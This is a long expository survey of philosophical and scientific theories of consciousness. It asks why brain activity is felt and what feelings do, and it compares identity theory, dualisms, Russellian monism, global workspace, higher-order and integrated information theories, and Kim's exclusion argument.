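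Critics accuse epiphenomenalists of a double standard because they trust the intuition that feelings are something more than brain activity but dismiss the intuition that feelings cause behaviour. Chalmers replies that people observe their own feelings but don't observe those feelings causing actions. They observe only that certain feelings regularly come before certain actions, which they would also observe if epiphenomenalism were true. He concludes that epiphenomenalism is coherent but inelegant. It also makes the match between feelings, behaviour and reports look like luck.

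### Interactionist dualism

Interactionist dualists believe in laws that run in both directions between brain and feeling, so that N produces pain and pain then changes what happens in the brain. *In Defence of Interactionism* (Koksvik 2006) argues for this view. Interactionism is probably closest to what most people believe, and it is the only one of these theories on which causal closure is false. Interactionists explain why N hurts in the same kind of way as epiphenomenalists, with the same limits.

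Brown claims that pain cannot open ion channels, partly because there is no mechanism by which it could. Chalmers thinks interactionists don't need one. Newton gave no mechanism by which one mass attracts another, and basic laws in general have no further mechanism behind them. If pain affects neurons by a basic law, there is no intermediate mechanism to find. This removes an objection in principle, but interactionists still need evidence that pain has this effect.

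Koksvik quotes Lewis, who called the everyday form of dualism "a worthy opponent, daring to face empirical refutation" and expected science to refute it. Testing it requires knowing what would count as a failure of closure. Papineau's *The Problem of Consciousness* suggests a version of closure about probabilities, which fails if feelings change the chances of physical events.

Suppose physicists could calculate that a certain nerve cell, given everything physical that affects it, has a 50% chance of firing. If it fired 65 times in 100 trials while the person was in pain, this would be surprising, because chance alone would produce 65 or more firings in fewer than one in 500 such experiments. Researchers would then have to repeat the result in other cells and people, and show that the excess grew and shrank with the pain. Ruling out an unknown physical influence would be difficult. Numbing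 the pain wouldn't do this, because the drug would also change the nerves. Nobody can yet calculate the chance of firing for a real cell in a living brain. Chalmers says that experiments have neither revealed nor ruled out such an effect.

Some interactionists look to quantum physics instead. A quantum system can be in a superposition, which combines several possible states, such as being in two different places. On the standard account, a superposition changes smoothly until a measurement leaves only one possibility. Physicists call this collapse, and they disagree about what counts as a measurement and whether collapse happens at all. Chalmers describes a theory on which conscious states can never be in superposition. If a brain were about to enter a superposition of two states with different feelings, only one feeling would occur, and the brain would end up in the matching state.

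Theories that place collapse at different points make slightly different predictions. In 2002 Chalmers thought the differences were far too small to measure, but an experiment might one day show that collapse happens when something affects a conscious brain and not before. That would be strong evidence that consciousness has physical effects, but it wouldn't show that pain sends people to the tap. If collapse follows the usual quantum probabilities, a feeling could make one outcome definite without making any particular outcome more likely. Chalmers accepts that consciousness would probably have to violate those probabilities to make an interesting difference to behaviour, which raises the earlier problem of the nerve cell that fires too often.

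A successful experiment might also lead to a dispute over what "physical" means. McLaughlin describes a dilemma that Hempel posed in 1969. "Physical" could mean whatever present-day physics describes, but that physics is incomplete, or whatever the final true physics will describe, but nobody knows what that includes. If physicists discovered that pain changes the chances of nerve cells firing, they might add pain to physics and say that closure still holds. Closure is therefore testable only if the definition of "physical" excludes feelings from the basic theory. McLaughlin understands closure this way and expects that nothing we learn about feelings will give physicists a reason to revise their theories.

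### Russellian monism

Anyone persuaded by the arguments against physicalism has to say either that feelings do nothing or that physics is incomplete. Russellian monism seems to avoid both, and Howell (2014) attributes its popularity to discomfort with this choice.

Russellian monism draws on a point Bertrand Russell made in the 1920s, that physicists describe things by their relations to other things. Mass, for example, is what makes an object resist acceleration. Similarly, the rules of chess define a bishop by how it moves, so players can use a piece of wood or a bottle top, but they have to use something. Russellian monists think the structure physicists describe must also belong to something, and that physics leaves open what that thing is like in itself. They propose that its nature consists of phenomenal properties or of simpler "protophenomenal" properties, which aren't feelings but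 make up feelings in the right combination. The first version is a form of panpsychism, the view that something like feeling exists throughout nature.

This view could answer both questions. A description of N leaves out the pain because it gives only the structure of N, and the pain is part of what has that structure. Someone who also knew the inner nature of N could perhaps see why it hurts. People who imagine zombies imagine the same structure with a different nature, or with none, so imagining zombies wouldn't show that N could occur without pain. Pain also has effects, because the things that open ion channels and move muscles are the things whose inner nature makes up the pain. The laws of physics remain true, and causal closure holds.

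Many people find it incredible that an electron could feel anything. McLaughlin adds that it wouldn't help much if electrons did have feelings, because someone could still ask why they have those feelings and not others, or none. A theory that gives electrons protophenomenal properties instead doesn't have to say that they feel, but nobody has any idea what such properties are like. Chalmers replies that this may only reflect our ignorance.

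### The combination problem

He thinks a more serious difficulty is explaining how the inner natures of countless particles could make up one person's pain. This difficulty, the combination problem, goes back to William James, who imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. But the cook has one experience in which the burn, the smell of the pan and the sound of the tap occur together. If each particle in the cook's brain had a tiny feeling, one might expect billions of separate feelings and nobody who feels them all.

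People understand well how physical parts make up physical wholes. For example, someone who understands how molecules slide past one another can see why they make up a liquid. Nobody has a comparable account of how the feelings of particles could make up a person's feeling. Until someone does, we can conceive of all the particles having their feelings while the cook has none. This is Levine's explanatory gap again, now between the particles' feelings and the cook's.

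The problem also affects the reverse question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a single particle's quality can't by itself be one of our sensations, since we experience no quality all the time. So even if the natures of particles have effects, the cook's pain may not. If the pain consists of those natures in combination, it can share their effects, as a wave shares the effects of the water in it. If the particles instead produce the pain as something new, by a further law, Russellian monists face the same choice between epiphenomenalism and interactionism as other dualists.

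### Denis Robinson's extension of Lewis's argument

Denis Robinson's point about quarks in *Epiphenomenalism, laws & properties* (Robinson, 1993) raises a problem for Russellian monists, who rely on particles having inner natures. If Lewis's reasoning about tastes is sound, which inner nature a particle has makes no physical difference.

Suppose the nature of some particles is part of what makes a cook's burn hurt, and that a different nature, with different laws to match, would have made it tickle. The cook would still go to the tap and say "it hurts." How the burn feels therefore seems to make no difference to what the cook does, as epiphenomenalists say of all feelings. In *Can the Russellian monist escape the epiphenomenalist's paradox?*, Chan considers the related question of whether Russellian monists can explain how our judgements about feelings depend on the feelings.

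Russellian monists can reply, as with Lewis's tastes, that the actual nature causes the behavior even if another nature could have caused it. But this shows only that something that hurts makes the cook go to the tap, not that the cook goes because it hurts.

To secure the stronger claim, Russellian monists have to deny that laws could connect any nature with any effects. Mørch's phenomenal powers view denies this for pain. Goff (2018), in *Revelation, Consciousness+ and the Phenomenal Powers View*, rejects her account because he finds no necessary connection with behaviour when he reflects on how pain feels. But he also believes that introspection reveals the essential nature of feelings, and he uses this belief to argue against physicalism: if physicalism were true, introspection would reveal the neurons in a pain. This creates a problem for him, because if introspection reveals everything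 essential to pain, and reveals no power to cause anything, pain seems to have no effects by its own nature.

Goff's solution is that pain is one aspect of a larger property, "pain+", which also has aspects that nobody feels. Pain+ produces avoidance by its nature, and the felt aspect contributes only in combination with the others. Introspection doesn't reveal this contribution because it doesn't reveal the other aspects. Denis Robinson's argument requires that one could swap the natures freely and keep the effects by changing the laws. If Goff is right, this is impossible. But Goff admits that we have no positive understanding of the unfelt aspects, so although he can say that hurting contributes to what the cook does, he can't say how.

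The table sets out the answers of each theory, with one defender and the main cost.

| Theory and defender | Why does N feel like this? | What does the feeling do? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theory (McLaughlin) | N is the feeling, though nobody can derive this from neuroscience | Whatever N does | An identity that stays puzzling even when all the physical facts are known |
| Functionalism (Lewis) | N plays the feeling's role, and nothing more needs explaining | Whatever the state in that role does | Seems to leave out how the feeling feels |
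| Illusionism (Frankish) | N has no felt quality and only seems to have one | The functional state causes behaviour, and there is no felt quality to add anything | Denies what seems obvious, and still has to explain the illusion |
| Epiphenomenalist dualism (William Robinson) | A basic law links N to the feeling | Nothing physical | Makes the match between feelings and behaviour look like luck |
| Interactionist dualism (Koksvik) | A basic law links N to the feeling | Changes what happens in the brain | Needs causal closure to fail, and nobody has found that it does |
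| Russellian monism (Goff) | The feeling is part of the inner nature of N | Helps to produce the effects that physicists describe | Nobody knows how tiny natures combine into one feeling, or whether it matters which natures they are |

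## How scientific theories of consciousness answer the two questions

Neuroscientists and psychologists have proposed theories of which brain processes are felt. People can accept one of these theories without taking sides among McLaughlin, Frankish and William Robinson, who disagree about what a feeling is and don't offer such theories themselves. For example, if the cook's burn hurts whenever the brain broadcasts information about it, the broadcast might be the pain, or it might produce the pain under a psychophysical law. According to *What is consciousness and what it is for*, recent theories mostly concern how consciousness arises and treat its biological function as secondary, if they address it at all. Several of them still have clear implications for what conscious states do.

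### Broadcasting information through the brain

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. Specialised systems do most of the brain's work and have limited contact with one another. The workspace briefly holds one consistent content at a time and makes it available to many of these systems. Information is conscious when it is in the workspace. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache later proposed a version in which long-range connections among the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex and other areas form the workspace. When activity caused by a stimulus crosses a threshold, the network suddenly amplifies and broadcasts it, an event they call ignition.

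If the signals from the cook's burnt hand enter the workspace, the systems for speech, memory and planning can all use them, so the cook can mention the burn, remember it and decide to go to the tap. This is a definite answer to the modest form of the reverse question, which asks what conscious states make possible that unconscious ones don't.

The psychologist White (2026), in *Three propositions about conscious experience and their implications for theories of consciousness*, objects that the broadcast would do this whether or not anyone is conscious of its content. He distinguishes having information from being conscious of it. For example, the brain has information about a red patch before the person sees red. Cells in the visual cortex respond to the colour about 60 milliseconds after the patch appears, but people become conscious of it only after 150 to 200 milliseconds. Baars had written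 that being conscious of an event seems to help people store a memory of it. White replies that what matters for memory is whether the information is available to memory systems. He argues that one could delete the word "consciousness" from workspace theories without changing how the workspace functions, and that they are really theories of access.

White is right that a description of the broadcast doesn't explain why it is felt. But he also claims that a system exactly like the human brain, but with nothing conscious in it, would work the same way. This doesn't follow from the deletion test. As in Smart's lightning example, a description can leave out the word "conscious" and still describe a conscious state. If the broadcast is the conscious state, no system could have one without the other. White's claim therefore relies on the Distinctness premise. Supporters of workspace theory who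 reject that premise can say that the feeling does whatever the broadcast does.

White's account of the urge to move raises a similar issue. He thinks the urge Libet's participants reported is a copy of the motor command, and that the brain compares this copy with the planned movement and releases the movement if the two match. He calls the copy a by-product that doesn't generate the action. But on his account the movement doesn't start until the brain has checked the copy, so the information that people experience as an urge does help control what they do.

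### Thoughts about one's own states

According to the philosopher David Rosenthal, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought that they are in it. *A heterodox defense of the actualist higher-order thought theory* gives the content of such a thought as "I, myself, am seeing red". Such theories are called higher-order because they explain consciousness by one mental state that represents another.

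Rosenthal thought animals obviously benefit from being awake, since they can then deal with their surroundings. But he found no credible function for the consciousness of particular states. In a passage that *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* quotes, he suggested that this consciousness probably arises with other states and processes that are "by-products of psychological processes already in place".

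The theory makes it natural to conclude that a state's being conscious adds little to what the state does. Suppose the burn puts the cook in a state that makes them protect the hand. The state can do this before the cook has any thought about it, and the thought mainly lets the cook report the state or reflect on it. Rosenthal's view differs from epiphenomenalism because the state and the thought can both have effects. Higher-order thoughts might still help people judge their own performance, which would fit the finding that the blindsight patient GY bet better in his normal field than in his blind field.

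Rosenthal explains consciousness in terms of how a person's mind appears to them. Whenever someone thinks "I am in pain", it seems to them that they are in pain. But Levine could ask why this thought should feel like anything, since people have many thoughts about themselves that don't hurt.

Critics also point out that someone could have the thought that they are in pain when the state it is supposed to represent doesn't exist. There would then seem to be something it is like for them to be in a state they are not in, which critics regard as a contradiction. Supporters defend the theories by arguing that people are aware of all their conscious states. Farrell (2017), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness*, notes that both arguments depend on how we understand "what it is like", and concludes that higher-order theories fail if they aim to account for what it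 is like to be in a conscious state.

### Conscious vision and life on land

Hakwan Lau's higher-order theory gives consciousness a clearer function. He proposes that a mechanism in the prefrontal cortex classifies activity in sensory areas as coming from a stimulus or as noise, a process he calls reality monitoring. A sensory state becomes conscious when this mechanism classifies it as perception.

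Michel and the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming have used this idea to explain why conscious vision evolved, and they defend their proposal against critics in a 2026 reply, *Looking ahead*. Their argument starts with evidence that people become conscious of what they see surprisingly late. In one illusion, a rectangle makes two parts of a straight line look misaligned, even if the rectangle appears 200 milliseconds after the line. In another experiment, people watched a moving stream of bars, the first of which had a small sideways shift. A bar with the opposite shift, shown up to 450 milliseconds later, cancelled the first shift, so people could no longer tell which way it had gone. Fleming and Michel reason that people can't yet have been conscious of the first image if a later one could still change how it looked.

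If so, conscious vision is too slow for immediate reactions. A baseball thrown at 100 miles an hour reaches the batter in about 375 milliseconds. Fish also have little time to react because water scatters light, and Fleming and Michel argue that a fish typically sees a predator only from a body length or two away. Animals on land can see about a hundred times farther and may have time to plan an escape. In computer simulations, prey that planned survived more often than prey that relied on habit, particularly when obstacles blocked some of the view.

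But an animal that imagines possible routes has to avoid confusing them with what it sees, and it has to decide when it has looked long enough to act. Fleming and Michel suggest that a reality-monitoring system solves both problems by selecting reliable perceptions, and that these are the conscious ones. The animal then has a stable picture of the present to plan from, although the quick simulations of each route are probably unconscious. They conclude that most fish don't see consciously, though some that live in cluttered places such as coral reefs might. They leave open whether an animal without conscious vision could feel pain.

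Their evidence that planning needs consciousness includes GY's failure to override a habit in his blind field. This is one of the few results that survive Michel's own criticism of experiments on what consciousness does.

Several critics doubt the timing. Phillips, in *Postdiction and the Speed of Consciousness*, argues that effects like these don't show that awareness is slow. People might, for example, see the first image accurately but forget it before they can report it. Fleming and Michel answer that one could say the same about any masked picture. Arstila and Railo, in *Too slow to see?*, argue that conscious perception can emerge at around 200 milliseconds and guide behaviour, and that the longer delays come from rare effects.

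Others doubt the story about fish. Allen, in *Fish see further than you might think*, argues that fish see what matters to them early enough that a 450-millisecond delay doesn't rule out conscious vision. He thinks that if reality monitoring is an important function of consciousness, consciousness probably evolved well before vertebrates moved onto land. Browning and Veit (2026) also suspect that consciousness is older than that move, and suggest that it had a role in slow decisions.

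Michael Herzog and Adrien Doerig, who helped to run the experiment with the bars, object in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons* that planning, reality monitoring and deciding when to stop looking can all happen without consciousness, so the proposal may leave consciousness without a function. Fleming and Michel could reply that being conscious is the same thing as being selected by the monitor, but evidence about timing and evolution can show at most why such a monitor would have been useful.

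### Experience as a structure of causes and effects

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, starts with experience instead of brain activity. Its supporters list features they consider self-evident in every experience, such as its unity, and derive what a physical system must be like to have them. They conclude that the system must influence itself as a whole, in a way that its parts would not if they were separated. They call the amount of this integration phi. A digital camera's sensor has little or none, because cutting it in half would not change how the cells in either half respond to light.

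According to the theory, an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects within such a system. Pain is one such structure and seeing red is another. The theory's answer to Levine is that N hurts because of its particular structure. The theory also seems to answer the reverse question, since a structure of causes and effects can hardly lack effects.

Supporters of integrated information theory deny that experience is tied to any psychological function. They accept that a network in which signals run only forwards could do everything a human brain does and feel nothing, and that a set of inactive logic gates could have experiences. The possibility of an unfeeling network doesn't show that feelings do nothing in people, but it does mean that no behaviour requires feeling. Supporters therefore need another explanation for why evolution produced brains that feel. One possibility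 is that integrated networks can do the same work with fewer parts.

The main criticism is that the evidence doesn't support the identity of consciousness with integrated information. Michel and Lau accept in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory* (2020) that measures of integrated information can help to tell whether someone is conscious, for example by distinguishing people who are awake from people in a coma. But a good sign of consciousness need not be consciousness itself. Awake people also think and remember better than people in a coma, so the measures might reflect those abilities instead. Supporters of workspace theory can accept the same results, because broadcasting might work best in a highly integrated network.

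Researchers also haven't measured the quantity that the theory identifies with consciousness. The time needed to calculate it grows faster than exponentially with the number of a system's parts, so they use approximations, which don't always agree. The case for this identity therefore rests mainly on the supposedly self-evident features of experience. Someone could accept that every experience is unified and still ask why a unified structure of causes should be an experience.

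### Returning signals and emergence

When someone looks at a picture, signals pass quickly from early visual areas of the brain to later ones, and the later areas send signals back. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks that people become conscious of the picture through this returning activity, called recurrent processing, around 200 milliseconds after they see it. The returning signals help the brain recognise the picture and can continue for longer if it is ambiguous, which suggests that one function of recurrent processing is to settle on an interpretation.

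White replies that signals also return during the first 100 milliseconds, when there is no evidence that people are conscious of the picture. So returning signals are not enough by themselves. He adds that recognising a shape as a face gives the brain more information about it, which is different from making that information conscious.

Some researchers instead describe consciousness as emergent, meaning it arises from many neurons working together. *Could we perceive the world differently than we do?* (2026), a University of Amsterdam paper, defends one such theory, neurorepresentationalism, and uses it to answer Kim's exclusion argument. *What is neurorepresentationalism?* (2022) describes the theory as the view that conscious experience is a survey of one's situation, built from the brain's best guesses about the body and its surroundings.

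Kim's argument is a problem for people who think consciousness has causal powers beyond those of its physical base. The Amsterdam paper rejects that assumption. It treats a felt representation and the corresponding activity of neurons as the higher and lower levels of one functional entity, so the feeling is not a separate cause that the neurons could exclude.

The paper also argues that the features of experience make planning possible. For instance, objects seem to stay in place when people move their eyes, and it would be hard to plan a reach for the tap if the kitchen seemed to jump at every glance. Hallucinations provide further evidence, because such misrepresentations can severely impair behaviour. People with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but believe that they can see.

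White's distinction applies here. These patients act badly because their brains have the wrong information, which could mislead them even if it were unconscious. So the cases show that planning needs an accurate survey, but not that the survey has to be felt.

The reply to Kim works if the felt level and the neural level are the same thing, as identity theorists say pain and N are, but Levine can then ask why this neural activity feels as it does. If the two levels are different things that always occur together, Kim can ask again what the felt level adds.

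*Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience* distinguishes two meanings of "emergent", weak and strong. Temperature emerges weakly from the motion of particles because physicists can explain it by that motion. A strongly emergent property has no such explanation, and consciousness seems to require strong emergence. Feinberg, in *Neurobiological emergentism*, claims that biology and evolution can resolve the explanatory gap by showing how feeling emerges from complex nervous systems. To meet Levine's standard, such an account would have to make it inconceivable that the right kind of nervous system could feel nothing.

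### The 2025 test of two theories

Researchers can test these theories when their supporters make different predictions about the brain. Supporters of workspace theory once took a brain wave called the P3b, which occurs about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, as a sign that information had become conscious. Later studies found the wave when people had to report a stimulus but not when they only looked at it, though they presumably saw it in both cases.

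*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test with 256 participants. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance which results would count against each theory, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with scanners or, in 34 people with epilepsy, with electrodes inside the brain.

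Workspace theorists predicted ignition in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared. In the main analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern. The researchers could tell from prefrontal activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but they mostly could not tell which way a face was turned, although participants could plainly see its direction.

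Integrated information theorists predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture was shown. Some electrodes there recorded such activity, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation between areas that the theory also required. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although participants could still see the face.

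Ferrante and colleagues point out that they tested where each theory locates consciousness in the brain, not the theory's mathematical or computational core. Supporters of a theory could therefore keep its core and change the location. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data.

The results have little bearing on the reverse question, because participants consciously saw all the pictures. This was sensible, since nobody could then blame a failed prediction on a weak signal, but an experiment without an unconscious condition can't show what being conscious of a picture adds. Even if every prefrontal electrode had shown ignition at the right moments, the explanatory gap would have remained, because people could still have asked why ignition feels like anything.

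A test like this can still count against an answer. If a theory says an experience is a certain structure at the back of the brain, and the experience lasts longer than the structure, the two are not identical. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can record from single nerve cells more widely in animals than in people, but animals can't say what they see.

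### What makes the chosen process conscious

White thinks the researchers behind all these theories find a process that seems to go with consciousness, say that consciousness "depends on" it, and mistake this for an explanation. He argues that a theory also needs a generative mechanism, an account of how the process makes anything conscious. He thinks no existing theory has one and nobody knows what one would look like.

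A reviewer suggested that the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff had explained how brain activity generates experience. They propose that consciousness comes from organised quantum events in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. White replies that the neurons involved in early, unconscious stages of vision have microtubules too. More importantly, he says, nobody has explained how the quantum events would generate an experience.

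Identity theorists can reject the demand for a mechanism that produces feeling, because they think the brain process is the feeling, not its cause. But they still need a reason to identify the feeling with one process and not another. When a healthy adult looks at a picture, signals return to early visual areas, information spreads widely through the brain, and the person can usually think about what they are seeing. Since these things normally happen together, finding them in conscious people doesn't show which of them, if any, is the feeling.

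The same difficulty arose with Levine's imagined aliens, who had D-valves instead of C-fibres, and it arises in practice with fish. Researchers could find out how far a fish sees, whether it plans and whether signals return to its early visual areas, and still disagree about whether it sees consciously. If they could explain why one of these processes is felt, they would know what to look for.

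## Whether the two questions are symmetrical

An answer to one question may not answer the other. Explaining why one brain process is felt and another isn't would answer Levine's question, but it might not show what the feeling does. Key and Brown, in *Making sense of feelings*, present the two problems as mirror images, with the familiar gap between neural activity and feelings matched by "a disjuncture in the reverse direction". The comparison is natural, since people can't see how brain activity could produce a pain or how a pain could then affect brain activity, but the two questions may not be equally puzzling or depend on the same assumptions.

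### A missing explanation and a surplus feeling

Levine's question starts from the fact that the burn hurts, which the cook doesn't doubt but which lacks an explanation. The reverse question starts from the cook's walk to the tap. Neuroscientists can already roughly explain that walk by tracing the movement back through muscles and nerves, but their explanation doesn't mention the pain.

Progress in neuroscience therefore affects the two questions differently. The more researchers learn about how nerve cells produce the walk, the less there seems to be for the pain to do, and the more pressing the reverse question becomes. The same discoveries leave Levine's gap roughly unchanged, or narrow it a little by matching features of pain with features of the nerves. If some nerve cells fired in a way that nothing physical could explain, interactionists might have found something for feelings to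 do, but they would be no nearer to explaining why brain activity hurts.

Scientists can also leave feelings out when they explain behaviour, but not when they study Levine's question, because there the feeling is what needs explaining. Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, thinks that much of cognitive science still practises "methodological epiphenomenalism", in which researchers accept that consciousness is real but see no need to mention it when they explain behaviour. He contrasts this approach with ethics, where pleasure and the absence of pain are leading candidates for what is worth wanting for its own sake. So a pain could be unnecessary for explaining what the cook does and still be what matters most about the burn.

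However, answering the reverse question with "nothing" makes it harder to explain why burns feel bad instead of good, and why the cook is right when saying "it hurts".

### Whether the badness of pain explains avoidance

Nothing about neurons firing seems to explain why there should be pain. The link from pain to behavior seems obvious, because pain is unpleasant and people naturally try to get rid of what is unpleasant. If this is right, anyone who has been in pain can see the answer to the reverse question, even though nobody can see the answer to Levine's.

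Mørch's phenomenal powers view relies on this difference. She thinks that someone who feels pain for the first time as an adult could tell from the feeling that people will try to avoid it. But someone who had never felt pain couldn't work out how it feels from being told that people avoid it.

The obvious test is to look at people who are in pain and don't avoid it. Many of them have a competing motive, such as preventing an infection by cleaning a wound. In one of Mørch's examples, Maya is so curious about pain that she touches a live wire and endures the pain until the current goes off. She never tries to let go, but Mørch thinks she would still know that the pain would have made her try if she had been less curious. This is plausible because holding on takes determination, unlike continuing to look at a red wall.

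A person with a stubborn headache may try painkillers and rest and then give up trying to relieve it, even with no competing motive. Mørch replies that people can't try to do what they believe is impossible, so pain makes people try to avoid it only if they think they might succeed. This restriction seems fair, since the same person would presumably take a new pill that worked.

Meditation is a harder case. Mørch expects some meditators to say they feel pain exactly as before but have no inclination to avoid it, and she accepts that her view is false if they are right. She suggests that meditation may change the pain itself, remove a fear that was making things worse, or produce a bliss that outweighs the pain. She points out that meditators can also be mistaken about their experiences.

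Any of this could be true, but she explains pain asymbolia in a similar way, by saying that the pain is no longer unpleasant. Such claims are hard to check, because one of the best signs that a pain is unpleasant is that the person wants it to stop. The cases therefore don't refute her view, but they are a weaker test of it than they seem.

A different doubt is whether the badness of pain makes people avoid it or only makes it reasonable to avoid it. Pautz describes a form of epiphenomenalism on which a pain in your hand gives you a reason to pull it out of the fire but doesn't cause you to. Perhaps it seems obvious only that people should avoid pain, not that its badness makes them do so. Mørch replies that even if we suppose that nothing is really good or bad, we can't conceive of pain making people pursue it because of how it feels.

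Even if she is right, an epiphenomenalist may have a way out. Mørch's more cautious argument starts from the premise that if pain has any effects in virtue of how it feels, it must prompt avoidance. An epiphenomenalist can accept this premise and say that pain has no effects. Mørch concludes that pain does have effects, partly because it seems to force us to try to avoid it, and she thinks we should trust appearances unless we have grounds to doubt them. Epiphenomenalists will say that causal closure gives them such grounds.

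The obvious link also covers only part of the route from the pain to the tap, the part from the pain to an effort to avoid it. Mørch treats both as events in the mind, and she accepts Hume's point that nobody can tell from the effort alone whether the body will move. If efforts are not brain activity, the step from the effort to the nerve cells is as hard to understand as the step from nerve cells to pain. If they are brain activity, then pain affects brain activity directly, and it is no longer obvious how. So the apparent asymmetry comes from comparing a step within the mind with a step between brain and mind, while steps between brain and mind look equally mysterious in both directions.

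*The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* suggests that Levine's question is misplaced for some feelings. According to this paper, it is reasonable to ask why the brain doesn't process visual information without any feeling, but "perverse" to ask the same about affective arousal, which the paper defines as the arousal of feeling. Asking how a feeling could be aroused without being felt is odd because of that definition. The paper locates this arousal in the brainstem, at the base of the brain, and someone who described the same activity as nerve cells firing could still sensibly ask why it is felt.

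### If feelings are brain states

Levine allowed that pain may well be brain activity N and still asked why N hurts, so his question remains if the identity theory is true. The strong form of the reverse question asks what the pain does once brain activity has done everything. If the pain is N, that question has a false premise, because it treats the pain as something separate from N when the pain does whatever N does.

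The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for physicalists who find this reassuring. Suppose N necessarily comes with pain, but nobody understands why. Neuroscientists can still explain the cook's behaviour entirely by N, and adding that N necessarily comes with pain gives "no understanding of how qualitative properties could make a difference to behavior". According to the encyclopedia, such a physicalist is arguably no better placed to explain behaviour than an epiphenomenalist.

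This is a strong objection to what Pautz calls emergent physicalism, the view that feelings are distinct from brain states but necessarily fixed by them. On that view the pain and N are still two things, and the pain may accompany N without causing anything. The objection is weaker against the identity theory. Someone who learns that table salt is sodium chloride can conclude that salt melts ice if sodium chloride does, without knowing why sodium chloride tastes salty. Likewise, if the pain is N, we can know that the pain sent the cook to the tap without understanding how something that feels like that could do so.

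Identity theorists still need a reason to believe the identity that doesn't already assume that feelings affect behaviour. Levine's main reason for being a physicalist was that they do, so it would be circular to use his physicalism to prove it.

In his review of Kim's book *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, which has the same title as the book, Melnyk explains why Kim doubts that such a reason exists. Philosophers often support identities by saying that they help to explain things. Kim replies that identities work only as "rewrite rules". Once N explains the cook's walk, "pain is N" lets us say that the pain explains it, but this only redescribes the first explanation. Melnyk answers that an identity can still improve an explanation by making it simpler, because the physicalist needs only one kind of thing where a dualist needs two. This is close to Smart's argument for the identity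 theory, and it doesn't assume that feelings have effects. It gives physicalists a reason to think that pain does whatever N does, though dualists will say that a simpler theory is no better if it leaves something out.

### Whether an answer to one is an answer to the other

An answer to the reverse question could help answer part of Levine's question. If, as Farkas argues, an unpleasant feeling suits a state that makes people avoid things, we can explain why the state that does this in humans goes with pain instead of pleasure.

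Farkas illustrates this with a variation on Mary, who has all the usual experiences and studies the nervous system, but is never told which brain process goes with which experience. Farkas thinks this Mary would eventually match them up herself.

Farkas accepts that this doesn't explain why there are matching feelings. The brain seems to use some visual information to guide movement without consciousness, and her account doesn't explain why other visual processing is conscious. It may not explain fine differences in feeling either, since a slightly more intense pain would work just as well for avoidance.

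The grid below shows which theories answer which question. A theory counts as answering the reverse question only if it gives feelings some effect or use. "Nothing" is a possible reply, but it doesn't count here because every theory would then have an answer. A theory answers Levine's question if it explains why a brain state feels as it does, or gives a good reason to think that nothing needs explaining.

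| | Answers Levine's question | Doesn't answer Levine's question |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers the reverse question** | Functionalism; the identity theory, if identities need no explaining | The identity theory, if this identity does need explaining; interactionist dualism; Key and Brown's proposal |
| **Doesn't answer the reverse question** | No current theory | Epiphenomenalist dualism |

Illusionists don't appear in the grid because they deny the existence of the felt qualities that both questions are about. Russellian monists would answer both questions if they could explain how the natures of particles combine into a person's pain, and why it matters which natures those are. Key and Brown belong in the top row only if a feeling can be useful without affecting behaviour, which is doubtful. The account of pain in *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine* belongs with epiphenomenalism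 at the bottom right.

### Kim's argument that the problems are tied

Kim argued in 2005 that the problems of consciousness and mental causation have "an interlocking fate". He thought that either both have a solution or neither does, and that the only possible solution is what he called functional reduction. This means defining a mental state by its causes and effects and then finding the physical state that fits the definition. His example of how it would work for pain runs roughly as follows:

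1. Jones's C-fibres are firing.
2. In humans, tissue damage makes C-fibres fire, and their firing produces winces and groans.
3. By definition, anyone in a state that results from tissue damage and produces winces and groans is in pain.
4. Therefore, Jones is in pain.

If the definition is correct, the argument explains why pain goes with C-fibre firing in humans, because being in pain requires nothing more than what C-fibres do. It also explains how Jones's pain can have effects, because that pain is just the firing of Jones's C-fibres and causes whatever the firing causes. One reduction would therefore answer both questions.

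Kim thought that functional reduction works for beliefs and desires but not for felt qualities. In his view, two people could have swapped feelings while functioning in the same way, so no functional definition captures how a feeling feels. He didn't rely on zombies, which according to Melnyk he considered incoherent. Since he also thought that functional reduction was the only solution, he concluded that felt qualities are irreducible and "causally impotent", a "mental residue" that physicalism can't accommodate. If he is right, every true theory of felt qualities belongs in the bottom right of the grid.

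Kim made one exception, for the similarities and differences between feelings. These show up in behaviour, for example when someone sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, so he thought they were reducible in principle and that the causal power of feelings was "not entirely lost". The difference between how a burn and a tickle feel could then help to explain what the cook does, but the particular way the burn feels could not. This is why Kim thought physicalism was not the whole truth but was near enough.

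Melnyk rejects the principle that an event can't have two sufficient causes unless they are like two fatal stab wounds. Drinking five whiskies is enough to make him tipsy, and so is drinking the alcohol they contain. These are different, because whisky isn't pure alcohol, but one being a cause doesn't prevent the other from being one too. Melnyk thinks a mental state and the physical state that realises it can both be causes in a similar way. If he is right, a feeling could have effects even though nobody could define it by them, and we could answer the reverse question without answering Levine's. However, whisky contains alcohol, and it is less clear how a felt quality is related to nerve cells.

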